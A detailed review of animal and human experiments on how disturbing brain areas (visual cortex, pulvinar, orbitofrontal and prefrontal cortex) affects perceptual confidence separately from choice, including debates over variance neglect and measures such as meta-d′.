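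All five models assumed that people used the same criteria for both stimulation sites, so the model comparison could not test that assumption. The volunteers had also been encouraged to use high and low confidence about equally often, and might have adjusted their ratings to do so. Rahnev and colleagues think this unlikely because nobody noticed a difference between the two kinds of block, and the gap in confidence was largest in the first pair, before anyone could have compared them. They acknowledge that mixing the two kinds of pulse within a block would resolve this. They also limit their explanation to small, unnoticed changes, since other TMS studies have found that accuracy and visibility ratings fall together.

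*Transcranial magnetic stimulation to visual cortex induces suboptimal introspection* (Peters, Fesi and colleagues, 2017) avoided rating criteria. On each trial, its 14 volunteers saw two brief displays, with a pulse during only one. They judged the tilt of the bar in each display and then said which bar had been more visible. The pulses lowered d′ by 1.11 on average.

The most informative trials had no bar in either display. On these, people picked the display with the pulse 61.4% of the time. A model predicted 58.2% if people were unaware of the noise the pulse added, and 42.7% if they knew how much it added and so trusted signals from that display less. When the researchers let awareness vary from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), the best fit was 0.04.

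That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 2% of the 646 trials had two blank displays, or roughly 13 per person, and the preference for the pulsed display was barely significant (p = 0.046). When both displays contained a bar and people were equally accurate on both, they picked the pulsed one 51.7% of the time, which was statistically compatible with both models. Still, the unaware model fitted the full set of judgments better, and the experiment suggests that people can fail to notice the noise even when it makes them much less accurate.

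### Adding noise to the dots

In the stimulation experiments, researchers had to infer the added noise from behaviour. In *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016) added noise to the dots instead, so that they could measure its effect on MT and MST neurons. In the ordinary display, motion coherence stays constant throughout a trial. In their "volatile" display, the computer drew a new coherence for every video frame, 75 times a second, from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25.6%. This made the motion uneven but left its average strength unchanged.

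Recordings from 26 single neurons and 21 small clusters confirmed that volatility made firing more variable, particularly when the motion was weak. Volatility also raised average firing slightly, but this increase largely cancelled out when the researchers subtracted the response to one direction from the response to the other. Because they recorded the sites separately, they had to assume a value for how strongly opposing groups of neurons vary together. The conclusion held for all three values they tried.

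One monkey and three people answered faster when weak motion was volatile. A model in which evidence adds up to a stopping level predicts this, because noisier totals reach that level sooner. A second monkey, which did the sure-bet task for 65,751 trials, opted out less often when the motion was volatile, although its accuracy hardly changed. The three people also reported higher confidence when the motion was volatile in displays that lasted 200 milliseconds.

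The researchers then asked whether the monkey had allowed for volatility at all. In one model, the monkey knew which type of display it was watching and used a separate table for each type to convert evidence into confidence. This model fitted far worse than one with a single shared table, by 252 points on the Bayesian information criterion, where a gap of 10 usually counts as strong evidence. In another model, the monkey worked out the volatility gradually. In the best fit, the correct table had a weight of only 1% after a full second, longer than any of the displays.

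A classifier could use the motion in the displays to tell the two kinds apart with 90% accuracy. But the monkey had done more than 100,000 trials with ordinary dots before it saw a volatile display, and it had no cue to which kind it was watching. Working out the volatility would have been a second decision that took extra time and effort. Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen do not know whether their subjects fell short of the best possible strategy, and they doubt that people and monkeys always use a single table.

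An earlier experiment found that people do make some allowance for noise. In *Variance misperception explains illusions of confidence in simple perceptual decisions* (Zylberberg, Roelfsema and Sigman, 2014), six people judged whether 60 short lines tilted left or right on average. The individual tilts spanned about 11, 22 or 45 degrees. For the same average tilt, a wider spread made the average harder to judge but made people more confident.

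To measure how much they allowed for the spread, the researchers compared the noise that limited each person's accuracy, σ_acc, with the noise that person seemed to assume when judging confidence, σ_conf:

σ_conf = *w* × σ_acc + (1 − *w*) × average σ_acc

A person with *w* = 1 allows fully for the noise, and one with *w* = 0 assumes the same average noise on every trial. The fitted values ran from 0.57 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.74. In the group data, the noise in judging the average tilt was about 2.6 degrees for the narrowest spread and 6.3 degrees for the widest. A person with *w* = 0.74 would treat these as about 3.0 and 5.8 degrees. This modest error was enough to make people more confident when the lines varied more. The effect was weaker in 25 other people, who earned the most points when their stated confidence matched their accuracy.

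### Where people do allow for noise

More variable evidence can raise or lower confidence. *The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence* reports that people judging the average colour of an array were less confident when the colours varied more. *Weighting Mean and Variability during Confidence Judgments* reports no overall preference for high or low variability when displays were matched for difficulty. Some people were more confident about variable displays and others about uniform ones, and these tendencies carried over from one session to the next (r = 0.69).

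Confidence may depend on where the noise comes from. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, people's confidence varied with the contrast of the items they had to average, but not reliably with how much the items differed from one another. The researchers conclude that people overlook noise that arises when the brain combines varied evidence. The contrast result is harder to interpret, because a faint image may provide weaker evidence, which would also make the simple machine less confident.

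In *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev (2026) reviews more than a decade of such experiments and considers "variance neglect" the most promising explanation for most cases in which confidence and accuracy diverge. He no longer defends the strong version, in which people use identical criteria regardless of the noise. People respond to large differences in reliability but adjust too little, as if the criteria for each condition shifted toward the other's.

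For stimulation of the visual cortex, Rahnev's review still relies on the 2012 TMS experiment and the 2014 monkey experiment. He describes stimulation in the monkey experiment as raising confidence, but this is true only of the small drop in opting out when the motion was near its most ambiguous. The 2025 brain-stimulation study he cites targeted the prefrontal cortex, so it did not test how people handle noise in sensory evidence.

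### Whole probability distributions

These results bear on the influential idea that the activity of a population of neurons represents a whole probability distribution. On this view, MT activity would indicate how plausible every direction of motion is. The distribution would be narrow when the evidence is good and wide when it is poor, so other areas could read uncertainty from its width.

Stimulating MT shifts confidence, but this is not evidence that sensory neurons represent a distribution, because the simple machine has no distribution and would show the same shift. In the noise experiments, confidence rose when a correct distribution would have become wider. This counts against the claim that confidence always reflects the current reliability of the evidence, but sensory neurons might still represent a distribution whose width the confidence circuit ignores.

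Another reply is that the brain may track familiar sources of noise but not artificial ones. To work out which directions could have produced a given pattern of firing, the brain needs to know how its neurons usually respond to each direction. It has learned this over a lifetime for dim light, fog and brief glimpses, which all change the image in recognisable ways. A magnetic pulse or an electric current adds noise without those changes. Even a brain that followed the rules of probability perfectly would then compute too narrow a distribution over directions if it relied on what it had learned about its normal neurons. Peters and colleagues favour this explanation, and Peters's *How can you be so sure?* (Vision Sciences Society, 2017) describes introspection failing when the brain's model of its own signals "abruptly becomes invalid."

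*Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* tested an artificial network that makes decisions and estimates its confidence in them. Adding random noise to the network's first layer lowered its accuracy but raised its confidence, as in Rahnev's volunteers.

The reply is plausible for currents and magnetic pulses, but less so for the tilted lines. People could see those lines plainly and received feedback after every trial, yet they still allowed for only about three-quarters of the change in noise. The reply also risks becoming impossible to disprove if every failure to allow for noise counts as proof that the noise was unfamiliar.

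One way to test whether a monkey estimates the noise in its evidence would be to make artificial noise familiar. Fetsch and colleagues moved from site to site and gave the monkeys no sign of when the current was on. An experimenter could instead stay at one site for months and mark the noisy trials with a coloured light. If the monkey still did not adjust, it might nevertheless have an estimate of the noise. In a detection experiment that Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen cite, people kept a single criterion even when a cue told them which kind of stimulus to expect. If the monkey did learn to opt out more on marked trials, it might only have learned that the light predicts fewer rewards. To rule that out, the experimenter would need to disturb the monkey's estimate of reliability without changing the evidence.

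## Does silencing the pulvinar lower confidence without changing choices?

In the main experiment on this question, monkeys opted out more often after researchers silenced part of the pulvinar, but they judged the stimuli as accurately as before. This would be expected if the pulvinar contributes to confidence but not to the choice itself. It would also be expected if the monkeys had become more cautious, or more reluctant to act on anything they saw on one side. Later experiments make this reluctance hard to dismiss as an explanation.

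### The experiment

In *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization*, Komura, Nikkuni and colleagues (2013) trained monkeys to sort displays of coloured, moving dots into two categories. Each display mixed upward and downward motion, and the monkeys answered by hand instead of looking at a target. The task got harder as the ratio of upward to downward dots approached even, which was the boundary between the two categories.

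Most pulvinar responses did not depend on what the monkey was seeing, such as the direction of the dots. But 163 of the 535 recorded neurons responded less as the display became more ambiguous. An observer could use such a neuron to tell how clear the display was, but not which category it belonged to. In LIP, by contrast, firing depends on which choice the monkey is leaning towards, and an observer has to infer confidence from how strongly the monkey leans.

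The researchers then gave the monkeys an escape option, their version of the sure bet, and tested 72 neurons. These fired most before correct choices, less before errors and least before the monkey opted out. However, the monkeys could opt out on every trial, so they could give up on a hard display early without ever categorising it. Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys had to settle on a direction first, because they could not count on being offered the sure bet. In the Komura task, low firing before opting out might therefore reflect the plan to opt out or the smaller reward that followed, as well as doubt about the category.

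To test whether the activity mattered, Komura and colleagues silenced the pulvinar by injecting muscimol at 22 sites in two monkeys. They detected no change in how well the monkeys categorised the dots. The monkeys opted out more often, but only when the dots appeared in the half of the visual field opposite the silenced pulvinar. This fits the anatomy, since each half of the brain mainly handles the opposite half of the visual field.

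A finding of no change in accuracy is convincing only if the task could have detected a change. For comparison, the researchers silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that passes signals from the eyes to visual cortex. The monkeys became worse at categorising the dots, which shows that the task could detect a loss of vision. They also opted out more, which was sensible because their answers were more likely to be wrong.

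The comparison also helps address the worry that silencing the pulvinar might have slightly degraded the monkeys' vision without the researchers noticing. A small loss of vision should have only a small effect on opting out. Suppose the evidence on each trial varies around an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the monkey chooses by its sign but opts out when it is within 0.5 of zero. The monkey would opt out on 24% of trials, and would get 84% right if it had to answer them all. Lowering the average evidence by a tenth raises opting out to 26% and reduces accuracy to 82%. Poorer vision can therefore explain extra opting out only if accuracy falls by a similar amount.

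### A weaker signal or a stricter criterion

The abstract of the 2013 paper presents pulvinar activity as encoding the monkey's certainty, partly on the strength of a model in which confidence is the distance between the stimulus value and the category boundary. If *x* is the value the monkey perceives on a trial and *b* is the boundary, then

confidence = |*x* − *b*|

and the monkey opts out when this distance is smaller than some threshold θ. The side of the boundary on which *x* falls determines the category, and the distance determines whether the monkey is willing to bet on it.

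Silencing part of the pulvinar might weaken the confidence signal by some factor *g* < 1. The monkey would then opt out whenever *g*|*x* − *b*| < θ, or |*x* − *b*| < θ/*g*. If the signal were halved (*g* = 0.5), the monkey would opt out whenever *x* was within 2θ of the boundary. It would opt out over the same range if the signal were intact but the monkey had become more cautious and doubled its threshold.

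The table applies this to the example above, with the boundary at zero and a normal threshold of 0.5.

| Average evidence | Opting out normally | Signal halved | Threshold doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ambiguous) | 38% | 68% | 68% |
| 1 | 24% | 48% | 48% |
| 2 (clear) | 6% | 16% | 16% |

The last two columns match because the two accounts predict the same response on every trial. Neither predicts a change in the category the monkey would choose. A model can reproduce the extra opting out equally well by shrinking the confidence signal or by raising the threshold, so more data from the same experiment would not distinguish the two accounts.

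The result is also weaker evidence than it seems for a confidence signal separate from the decision. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, a theoretical paper on how people and animals judge their own choices, cites the experiment as support for the idea that the brain keeps one variable for deciding and another for assessing the decision. The result is consistent with that idea, but a brain with only one variable could behave the same way. When the boundary is at zero, the choice depends only on the sign of *x*, which halving *x* doesn't change. So if the pulvinar merely amplifies evidence that already contains its noise, silencing it would leave every choice the same and still push more trials under the threshold. Silencing the lateral geniculate nucleus would weaken the evidence before later stages add their noise, which would also make the choices less accurate.

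### Measurements that could separate them

Experimenters could learn more by checking which trials the monkey opts out of. In the example with an average evidence of 1, the monkey is normally right on 91% of the trials it chooses to answer. If silencing halves the signal or doubles the threshold, the monkey answers only trials with stronger evidence, and its accuracy on them rises to 96%. If the extra opt-outs fall at random, accuracy stays at 91%. If the monkey can no longer tell at all which of its decisions are good, accuracy falls to 84%, the same as if it had no way to opt out.

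The experiment would need to offer a sure bet on only some trials, as in Kiani and Shadlen's design, so that accuracy when the monkey can't opt out can serve as the baseline. Varying the size of the sure reward would also help. A larger reward makes the monkey opt out more often, and each size gives an opt-out rate paired with an accuracy on the trials where the monkey declines the sure bet. If silencing only makes the monkey more cautious, these pairs should stay on the curve they form in sessions without silencing. If silencing makes the confidence signal less informative, accuracy should fall below that curve.

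A signal that is weaker but no less informative is harder to detect. If caution adds a fixed amount to the threshold, experimenters can detect the weaker signal by using the different reward sizes again. Suppose three sure rewards normally produce thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Halving the signal has the same effect as raising them to 0.5, 1 and 2, while a fixed increase of 0.5 would raise them to 0.75, 1 and 1.5. The effects are the same for the middle reward but differ for the other two. If caution instead multiplies the threshold, this test can't distinguish the two, and experimenters would have to record from the neurons that receive the pulvinar's output to see whether the signal reaching them has shrunk.

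The monkeys opted out more only when the dots appeared on one side, which rules out some kinds of caution. If the drug had made them tired, less thirsty, generally averse to risk or generally keener on the escape response, they should have opted out more wherever the dots appeared. The remaining possibility is a threshold that applies to one side only, and other experiments on the pulvinar have found something very similar.

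### Spatial choice and attention

Damage to the pulvinar can cause spatial neglect, in which people or animals tend to ignore things on the side opposite the damage even though they can still see them. *Pulvinar inactivation disrupts selection of movement plans* (2010) reports this kind of neglect in monkeys after researchers temporarily silenced the dorsal pulvinar, its upper part, on one side. The monkeys explored the opposite side less and were less likely to choose targets there, whether they responded with their eyes or their hands. Neither a blind area nor a basic movement problem could explain this.

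Wilke, Kagan and Andersen (2013), in *Effects of Pulvinar Inactivation on Spatial Decision-making*, asked whether monkeys overlook targets on the side opposite a silenced pulvinar or just don't want them. Two monkeys saw one or two cues, whose colours indicated how much water each target would bring. They kept their gaze still for five seconds and then looked at a remembered location. When two targets offered the same reward, silencing the pulvinar reduced choices of the opposite side from 78% to 42% in one monkey and from 31% to 5% in the other. But when the target on that side was worth three times as much as the other, the monkeys still chose it on 79% and 96% of trials, compared with 96% and 100% normally.

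Offering more water on the opposite side helped much more than making the target there brighter. In sessions that tested both methods in the first monkey, it chose that side on 70% of trials when it offered more water and on 40% when it held the brighter target. A monkey could not have known that a target was valuable without noticing it. The monkeys could also still remember a single target's location and look at it, although they started the movement slightly later. Wilke and colleagues conclude that the dorsal pulvinar helps to determine how desirable a movement goal is.

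Silencing could also increase opting out by making the gamble less desirable. When dots appear in the affected half of its visual field, the monkey chooses between betting on its judgment of them and taking a small reward that does not depend on them. If silencing made acting on anything on that side less attractive, the monkey would take the small reward more often without being any less sure of the category. Offering a larger prize for correct answers would not distinguish this explanation from lower confidence, since a monkey with real doubts would also gamble more readily for a larger prize.

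In the Komura task, by contrast, the monkeys answered by hand, so they did not have to look towards the affected side, and there was no competing stimulus on the other side. The desirability of an eye movement is therefore not enough by itself to explain the Komura result. Still, the 2010 experiment also found problems with hand movements, and *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit* (Kaduk, Wilke and Kagan, 2024) showed that competition does not require a second stimulus.

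Two monkeys had to look at a red dot and ignore dots of other colours. Yellow distractors were easy to tell from red, and orange ones were hard. Each trial showed either one dot or two dots on opposite sides, and when no dot was red, the monkey earned its reward by keeping its gaze on the centre. The researchers ran seven sessions with the dorsal pulvinar silenced on one side and seven control sessions in each monkey, with about 25,000 trials in all.

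The option to stay put made it possible to separate two kinds of failure. If silencing makes red and orange harder to tell apart on the affected side, the monkey should look at fewer red dots and more orange ones there. This lowers d′, the measure of how well it distinguishes the two colours. If silencing makes the monkey reluctant to select anything on that side, it should look at fewer dots of both colours. This shifts its criterion, meaning how readily it selects a dot, without changing d′.

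The results mostly fitted a reluctance to look toward the affected side. When two identical dots appeared, both monkeys shifted their criterion away from that side, and d′ for the difficult colours did not change significantly there. With a single dot, both monkeys' criterion shifted in the same direction, but the shift was significant in only one. In earlier experiments, silencing did not stop monkeys from looking at a lone target, but they had no other way to earn a reward. Kaduk and colleagues suggest that just having the option to keep looking at the centre created enough competition to expose the problem.

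The bias towards one of two red dots is the least informative result, because the researchers chose the drug dose in pilot sessions to produce such a bias. The trials with distractors are a better test. In these, one monkey had a lower d′ in several conditions, including on both sides when a red dot appeared opposite a distractor. The researchers attribute most of the reduction to a floor effect. Suppose a monkey normally looks at 98% of red dots and 2% of distractors, which gives a d′ of 4.1. If reluctance to look lowers the first figure to 90%, the second would have to fall to about 0.2% for d′ to stay the same. A single session has too few trials to measure a rate that low, so d′ appears to drop to 3.3 even though the monkey confuses the colours no more than before.

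That explanation works for trials on which the monkey rarely looked at distractors in the first place. For the drop on the unaffected side, Kaduk and colleagues suggest that this monkey normally compared the two dots directly, and that its bias interfered with the comparison. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data, so the claim that perception was spared is better supported for the first monkey than for the second.

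Like opting out, keeping its gaze on the centre lets a monkey avoid acting on the stimulus. In Kaduk's task, however, a monkey that did this earned nothing if the dot was red. A shift towards looking at the centre is therefore more naturally read as a change in what the monkey is inclined to do than as a judgment about the odds, particularly when the red dot was easy to recognise. The experiment did not measure confidence, and Kaduk and colleagues leave open the direction of the link between confidence and the shift in criterion. Lower confidence in stimuli on one side might make a monkey avoid them, or a criterion that has shifted away from that side might make the monkey seem less confident.

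An experimenter could separate these explanations by replacing the dots on some trials with a plain light that always signals, say, a 70% chance of reward, so that the monkey has nothing to categorise and only chooses between gambling and the sure bet. If silencing still made the monkey avoid gambles when the light appeared on the side opposite the silenced pulvinar, the extra opting out in the Komura experiment would probably reflect a general reluctance to act on that side. If silencing affected only the gambles on dots, that would be much better evidence for a loss of perceptual confidence.

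Stimulation experiments also suggest that the pulvinar influences choice and attention. Dominguez-Vargas, Schneider and colleagues (2017), in *Electrical Microstimulation of the Pulvinar Biases Saccade Choices and Reaction Times*, found that a current in the dorsal pulvinar changed which target monkeys looked at, depending on when it was applied. In *Causal role for pulvinar burst firing in thalamo-cortical attention control* (2025), stimulation triggered short bursts of pulvinar activity and improved target detection. The second result suggests that the pulvinar may not act only after perception is complete. Neither experiment tested confidence, and no one seems to have repeated the Komura experiment with a design that separates confidence from caution.

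### One circuit for both roles

Jaramillo, Mejias and Wang (2019), in *Engagement of Pulvino-cortical Feedforward and Feedback Pathways in Cognitive Computations*, built a computer model in which the pulvinar affects both spatial choice and confidence. The model has two connected cortical areas and a pulvinar that exchanges signals with them. In each area, two groups of neurons, each favouring a different option, compete until one fires strongly and suppresses the other.

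For spatial choice, the two groups represent targets on the left and right. The pulvinar normally boosts both. When the researchers removed this boost on one side, competition between the groups amplified the imbalance, and the model chose the affected side less often and more slowly. Raising the reward on that side partly restored the choices, as it did in the monkeys.

For confidence, the groups stand for opposite directions of motion, and each affects the pulvinar by two routes. One excites the pulvinar directly and strengthens with use. The other inhibits it through the thalamic reticular nucleus, a thin layer of inhibitory neurons around the thalamus, and weakens with use. A cortical group that fires fast therefore has a net excitatory effect, while one that fires slowly has a net inhibitory effect. If *r*_A and *r*_B are the firing rates of the two groups, the pulvinar's activity approximately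 follows

|*r*_A − *r*_B|

This is large when either direction has clearly won and small when the competition is close. It would explain why the pulvinar neurons followed the clarity of the display and not its category, and how activity like that in LIP could be turned into a single number for confidence. The evidence for these changing connections came from the part of the thalamus that handles touch, with similar findings in the rodent pulvinar, so it is an assumption that the monkey pulvinar has them too.

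The simulated animal opts out if the two cortical groups differ by less than 4 spikes per second at the deadline for deciding. Removing the pulvinar's feedback to cortex makes it opt out more, especially on difficult trials, and Jaramillo and colleagues note that this agrees with the Komura experiment. But nothing in the model compares the pulvinar's own activity with a threshold. The animal opts out more because the cortex has lost some excitation, so its two groups differ less at the deadline.

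The model shows that a brain area can carry a readable confidence signal, and that silencing that area can increase opting out, even if no other area uses the signal to judge the decision. The pulvinar could be supporting the competition from which confidence arises. This explanation is closer to the single-variable account than to a separate confidence system, and it does not require the monkey to become more cautious.

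The model does not yet fully explain the behaviour. The confidence simulations use one cortical area with two directions of motion and no left or right side, so they do not show why the effect should be limited to dots on one side. The researchers also used somewhat different settings for the confidence and spatial tasks. They have shown that the same general design can produce both effects, but not that one fixed circuit produces both at the observed sizes.

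Unlike the other accounts, the model predicts an effect on choices. When the simulated animal could answer at any time and could not opt out, removing the pulvinar made its decisions slower and slightly more accurate, mostly when the motion was weak, because the competition took longer and more evidence could accumulate. A higher threshold for opting out should not have this effect. Experimenters could test the prediction by silencing the pulvinar while monkeys judge dots at their own pace, and could record from LIP at the same time to see whether activity for the two directions separates more slowly.

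## Where else does disturbing the brain change confidence but not choice?

Researchers have reported that disturbing frontal areas of the brain changes confidence but not choice in rats, monkeys and people, although they disagree about the human results. Silencing the pulvinar made monkeys opt out more often, but they may only have become more cautious. In most of the frontal experiments on animals, researchers also measured whether the animals' confidence still distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones.

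### Measuring metacognitive sensitivity

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a subject's confidence separates correct decisions from errors. It differs from accuracy and from metacognitive bias, which is the general tendency to report high confidence. Someone who gets 75% of answers right and says "certain" every time has a strong bias and no sensitivity.

One simple measure is the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether the answer was right and whether the subject bet high. Phi is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when the subject bets high on every correct answer and low on every error. But phi also depends on bias and accuracy. The table shows this for a subject who chooses by the sign of the evidence and bets high when the evidence is far enough from zero. The evidence varies between trials with a standard deviation of 1.

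| Average evidence | Distance from zero needed for a high bet | Accuracy | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 84% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 2 | 84% | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 69% | 0.20 |

In all three rows, the subject bases its bets on exactly the same evidence as its choices. Yet phi drops by at least 40% when the subject becomes more reluctant to bet high or when the evidence gets weaker.

Many researchers therefore prefer meta-d′. d′ measures how well a subject's choices tell two stimuli apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the subject's pattern of confidence in right and wrong answers. It equals d′ in every row of the table, and falls below d′ if confidence rests on worse information than the choice does. Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues point out in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex* (2017) that meta-d′ stays nearly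 the same when a subject becomes more or less willing to report high confidence.

### Rats waiting for water

The orbitofrontal cortex lies just above the eyes and helps animals predict the outcomes of their actions. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, trained ten rats to judge which of two odours dominated a mixture. A rat sniffed the mixture at a central port, then chose by putting its snout into a port on the left or right. If it was correct, water arrived after a delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds. If it was wrong, nothing happened, so it had to decide when to give up and start a new trial. On 10 to 15% of correct trials, the researchers withheld the water to measure how long the rat would wait. Each of these trials therefore gave them both a choice and a graded measure of confidence, the waiting time.

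The longer a rat waits without getting water, the more likely it is that it chose wrongly. It should leave when the expected rate of reward from staying falls below the rate it could earn by starting again. Lak and colleagues derived the best waiting time for a rat whose probability of being right is *C*:

waiting time = τ × ln[ *C* / (1 − *C*) × (1 − κτ) / κτ ]

Here τ sets how spread out the delays are (1.5 seconds in this experiment), and κ is the average reward rate from starting again. If κτ is 0.1, for example, a rat that is 60% sure should wait 3.9 seconds, and one that is 90% sure should wait 6.6 seconds. The waiting time increases linearly with the log odds of being right, which Fetsch and colleagues also used to model their monkeys' bets.

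The rats behaved much as the formula predicts. Their accuracy rose from chance on the shortest waits to nearly perfect on the longest. When the mixture was easier, they waited longer after correct choices but gave up sooner after errors. This makes sense because a rat usually gets an easy mixture wrong only when its evidence falls just on the wrong side of the boundary. A later rat experiment, *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, found that waiting time reflects confidence much better than reaction time does.

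Lak and colleagues then silenced the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides with muscimol. Their main results come from four rats and compare drug sessions with sessions with saline or no injection. The drug did not detectably change the rats' accuracy or average wait, but waiting time became a poorer guide to whether they were right, because they waited less after correct choices and longer after errors.

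In five other rats, the tubes that delivered the drug missed the target. Two of these rats became less accurate, because the drug reached a region that processes smell. This shows that the task could detect a sensory loss. In the other three, the tubes were too far to the side, and the drug had no effect.

Impatience can't explain the main result, because an impatient rat would also leave sooner after errors. Random timing errors can't explain it either, because they would spread out the waiting times without bringing the averages after right and wrong choices closer together. But the rats might still have known how sure they were and just stopped using that knowledge to decide how long to wait.

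Other experiments make this a serious possibility. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity* (2026), researchers silenced the same area in eight mice. The mice then stopped shifting the usual timing of their responses when the probability of a beep changed. *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting* (2020) reports that stimulating serotonin inputs to the orbitofrontal cortex makes animals more willing to wait for a reward. The area may therefore help turn many kinds of expectation into a waiting time.

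Lak and colleagues think that regions involved in the perceptual decision probably compute choice and confidence together, then pass confidence on to the orbitofrontal cortex. Masset, Ott and colleagues, in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, describe a confidence signal there that generalises across senses and behaviours, which supports a broader role for the area than timing. Because this evidence comes from recordings, experimenters would still need to test that role by silencing the area while rats report confidence in some way other than waiting.

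### Monkeys betting on their memories

In *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*, Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues (2017) asked whether monkeys need particular brain areas to judge their own memories. Two macaques saw a list of four pictures. Later they saw a single picture beside a "not seen" symbol, and had to choose the picture if it had been on the list and the symbol if it had not. They then bet high or low on their answer.

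In brain scans, part of frontal area 9 was more active before high bets on the first three pictures in the list, and part of frontal area 6 was more active before high bets on the last one. The researchers silenced each area with muscimol in nine sessions and compared the monkeys' performance before and after the injection. Silencing area 9 made bets on the earlier pictures less accurate, and silencing area 6 did the same for bets on the last picture. Neither injection detectably changed how well the monkeys recognised the pictures, and saline had no effect on the bets.

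This selectivity is the best evidence against a change in motivation. A monkey that cared less about juice, or disliked risk more, should have bet differently on all the pictures. A change in betting habits can lower phi, the main measure, but the researchers found the same split between the two areas using the difference between meta-d′ and d′. The result for area 6 is less secure than the result for area 9, since it only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.046, against 0.0014 for area 9).

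A year later, Miyamoto, Setsuie and colleagues (2018), in *Reversible Silencing of the Frontopolar Cortex Selectively Impairs Metacognitive Judgment on Non-experience*, looked at bets on pictures that had not been on the list. Silencing spots in area 10, at the front of the brain, selectively impaired these bets. This fitted the scans, in which activity in area 10 predicted how well the monkeys bet on new pictures, while activity in area 9 predicted how well they bet on pictures they had seen (Juntendo University, 2018).

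These results suggest that different areas help to assess different kinds of memory, since damage to a single general confidence system should have impaired all of the bets. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, studied monkeys with permanent brain damage and found that judging their own memory depended on the upper part of the prefrontal cortex but not on the orbitofrontal cortex. This is evidence against the orbitofrontal cortex being essential for every kind of confidence, though it doesn't contradict the rat experiment, which tested smell and measured waiting time.

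Animals may also find another way to judge their answers. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (2022) used waiting time to measure confidence in monkeys. Normally, how fast a monkey answered was unrelated to how long it then waited. When the researchers disturbed area 46d, also in the prefrontal cortex, the monkeys began to rely on their response times to decide how long to wait, and their waits still carried some information about accuracy. Slow answers are often wrong, so an animal can use its own speed as a rough substitute for other information about its decision.

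### Choosing which problem to attempt

A 2026 experiment tested a related ability, predicting success before making a decision. Miyamoto, D’Ambrogio and colleagues, in *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, let monkeys choose which of two moving-dot displays to judge:

- White dots varied in motion coherence. A correct answer always earned a reward, so the monkey's chance of getting one depended on its own performance.
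- Blue dots all moved together, so the monkey rarely got the direction wrong. The number of dots, from 10 to 90, showed the percentage chance of a reward for a correct answer.

The best choice depended on whether the monkey's chance of judging the white dots correctly was higher than the odds offered by the blue ones. The chosen display turned by 90 degrees before the monkey judged its direction, so the monkey could not work out the answer in advance.

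The researchers disturbed two neighbouring prefrontal areas with focused ultrasound over 80 sessions in three monkeys, including control sessions. Disturbing area 45a changed how the monkeys used their own chance of success, while disturbing area 47/12o made them pay less attention to the odds shown by the blue dots. Neither changed how accurately they then judged the motion. *Identification and disruption of a neural mechanism for accumulating prospective metacognitive information*, an earlier study of people by Miyamoto, Trudel and colleagues, had linked the anterior lateral prefrontal cortex to similar predictions. Disturbing that area impaired people's choice of which problem to attempt, but not their later judgments.

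The difference between the two monkey areas again argues against a general loss of interest in rewards. But disturbing area 45a reversed the effect of the white dots' coherence, so that the monkeys tended to avoid the white display when it was easy. If they had simply lost their estimate of how well they would do, coherence should have stopped mattering. The researchers suggest that without a reliable estimate, the monkeys became averse to that option, so the ultrasound may have altered their preferences as well as their self-assessment. In addition, the task measures a forecast, and an animal could forecast badly but still know how sure it was once it had decided.

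### Magnetic stimulation of human prefrontal cortex

The best-known claim that disturbing the brain changes people's confidence but not their choices comes from Rounis and colleagues (2010), who applied TMS to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper sides of the frontal lobes. They delivered rapid, weak pulses for 20 seconds on each side and finished before the task resumed, so the noise and tapping could not distract participants. Researchers think this stimulation suppresses the cortex beneath the coil for up to 20 minutes.

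The 20 participants briefly saw a square and a diamond, one on each side of the screen, followed by a mask that made the shapes hard to see. They reported which shape was on which side and whether their view had been clear or unclear. After real stimulation, but not after sham stimulation, their clarity ratings became less informative about whether their answers were right.

The computer kept adjusting the contrast of the shapes so that people stayed about 75% correct. Unchanged accuracy is therefore little evidence by itself that their vision was unaffected, since people with poorer vision would have needed higher contrast to stay at 75%. They needed less contrast after both real and sham stimulation, probably because they were improving with practice.

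Bor and colleagues tried to replicate the result with 90 volunteers in five groups. They asked volunteers about confidence instead of clarity, and they stimulated the top of the head in the control group instead of using a sham. They analysed data from 53 people and found no loss of metacognitive sensitivity after stimulation of the prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex or both. A second experiment, which compared prefrontal and control stimulation in the same people, also found no loss.

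The two teams differed most in which data they kept. Signal detection measures become unstable when someone almost always or almost never reports high confidence. For someone who makes 75 errors in 300 trials, going from one confident error to two shifts the transformed score used to calculate meta-d′ by 0.28, while going from 30 to 31 shifts it by only 0.03. Bor and colleagues excluded anyone with a rate below 5% or above 95%. By that rule, 13 of the 20 people in the original study had at least one unstable block. When Bor and colleagues put the unstable data back into their own analysis, they found a significant impairment, which they regard as invalid.

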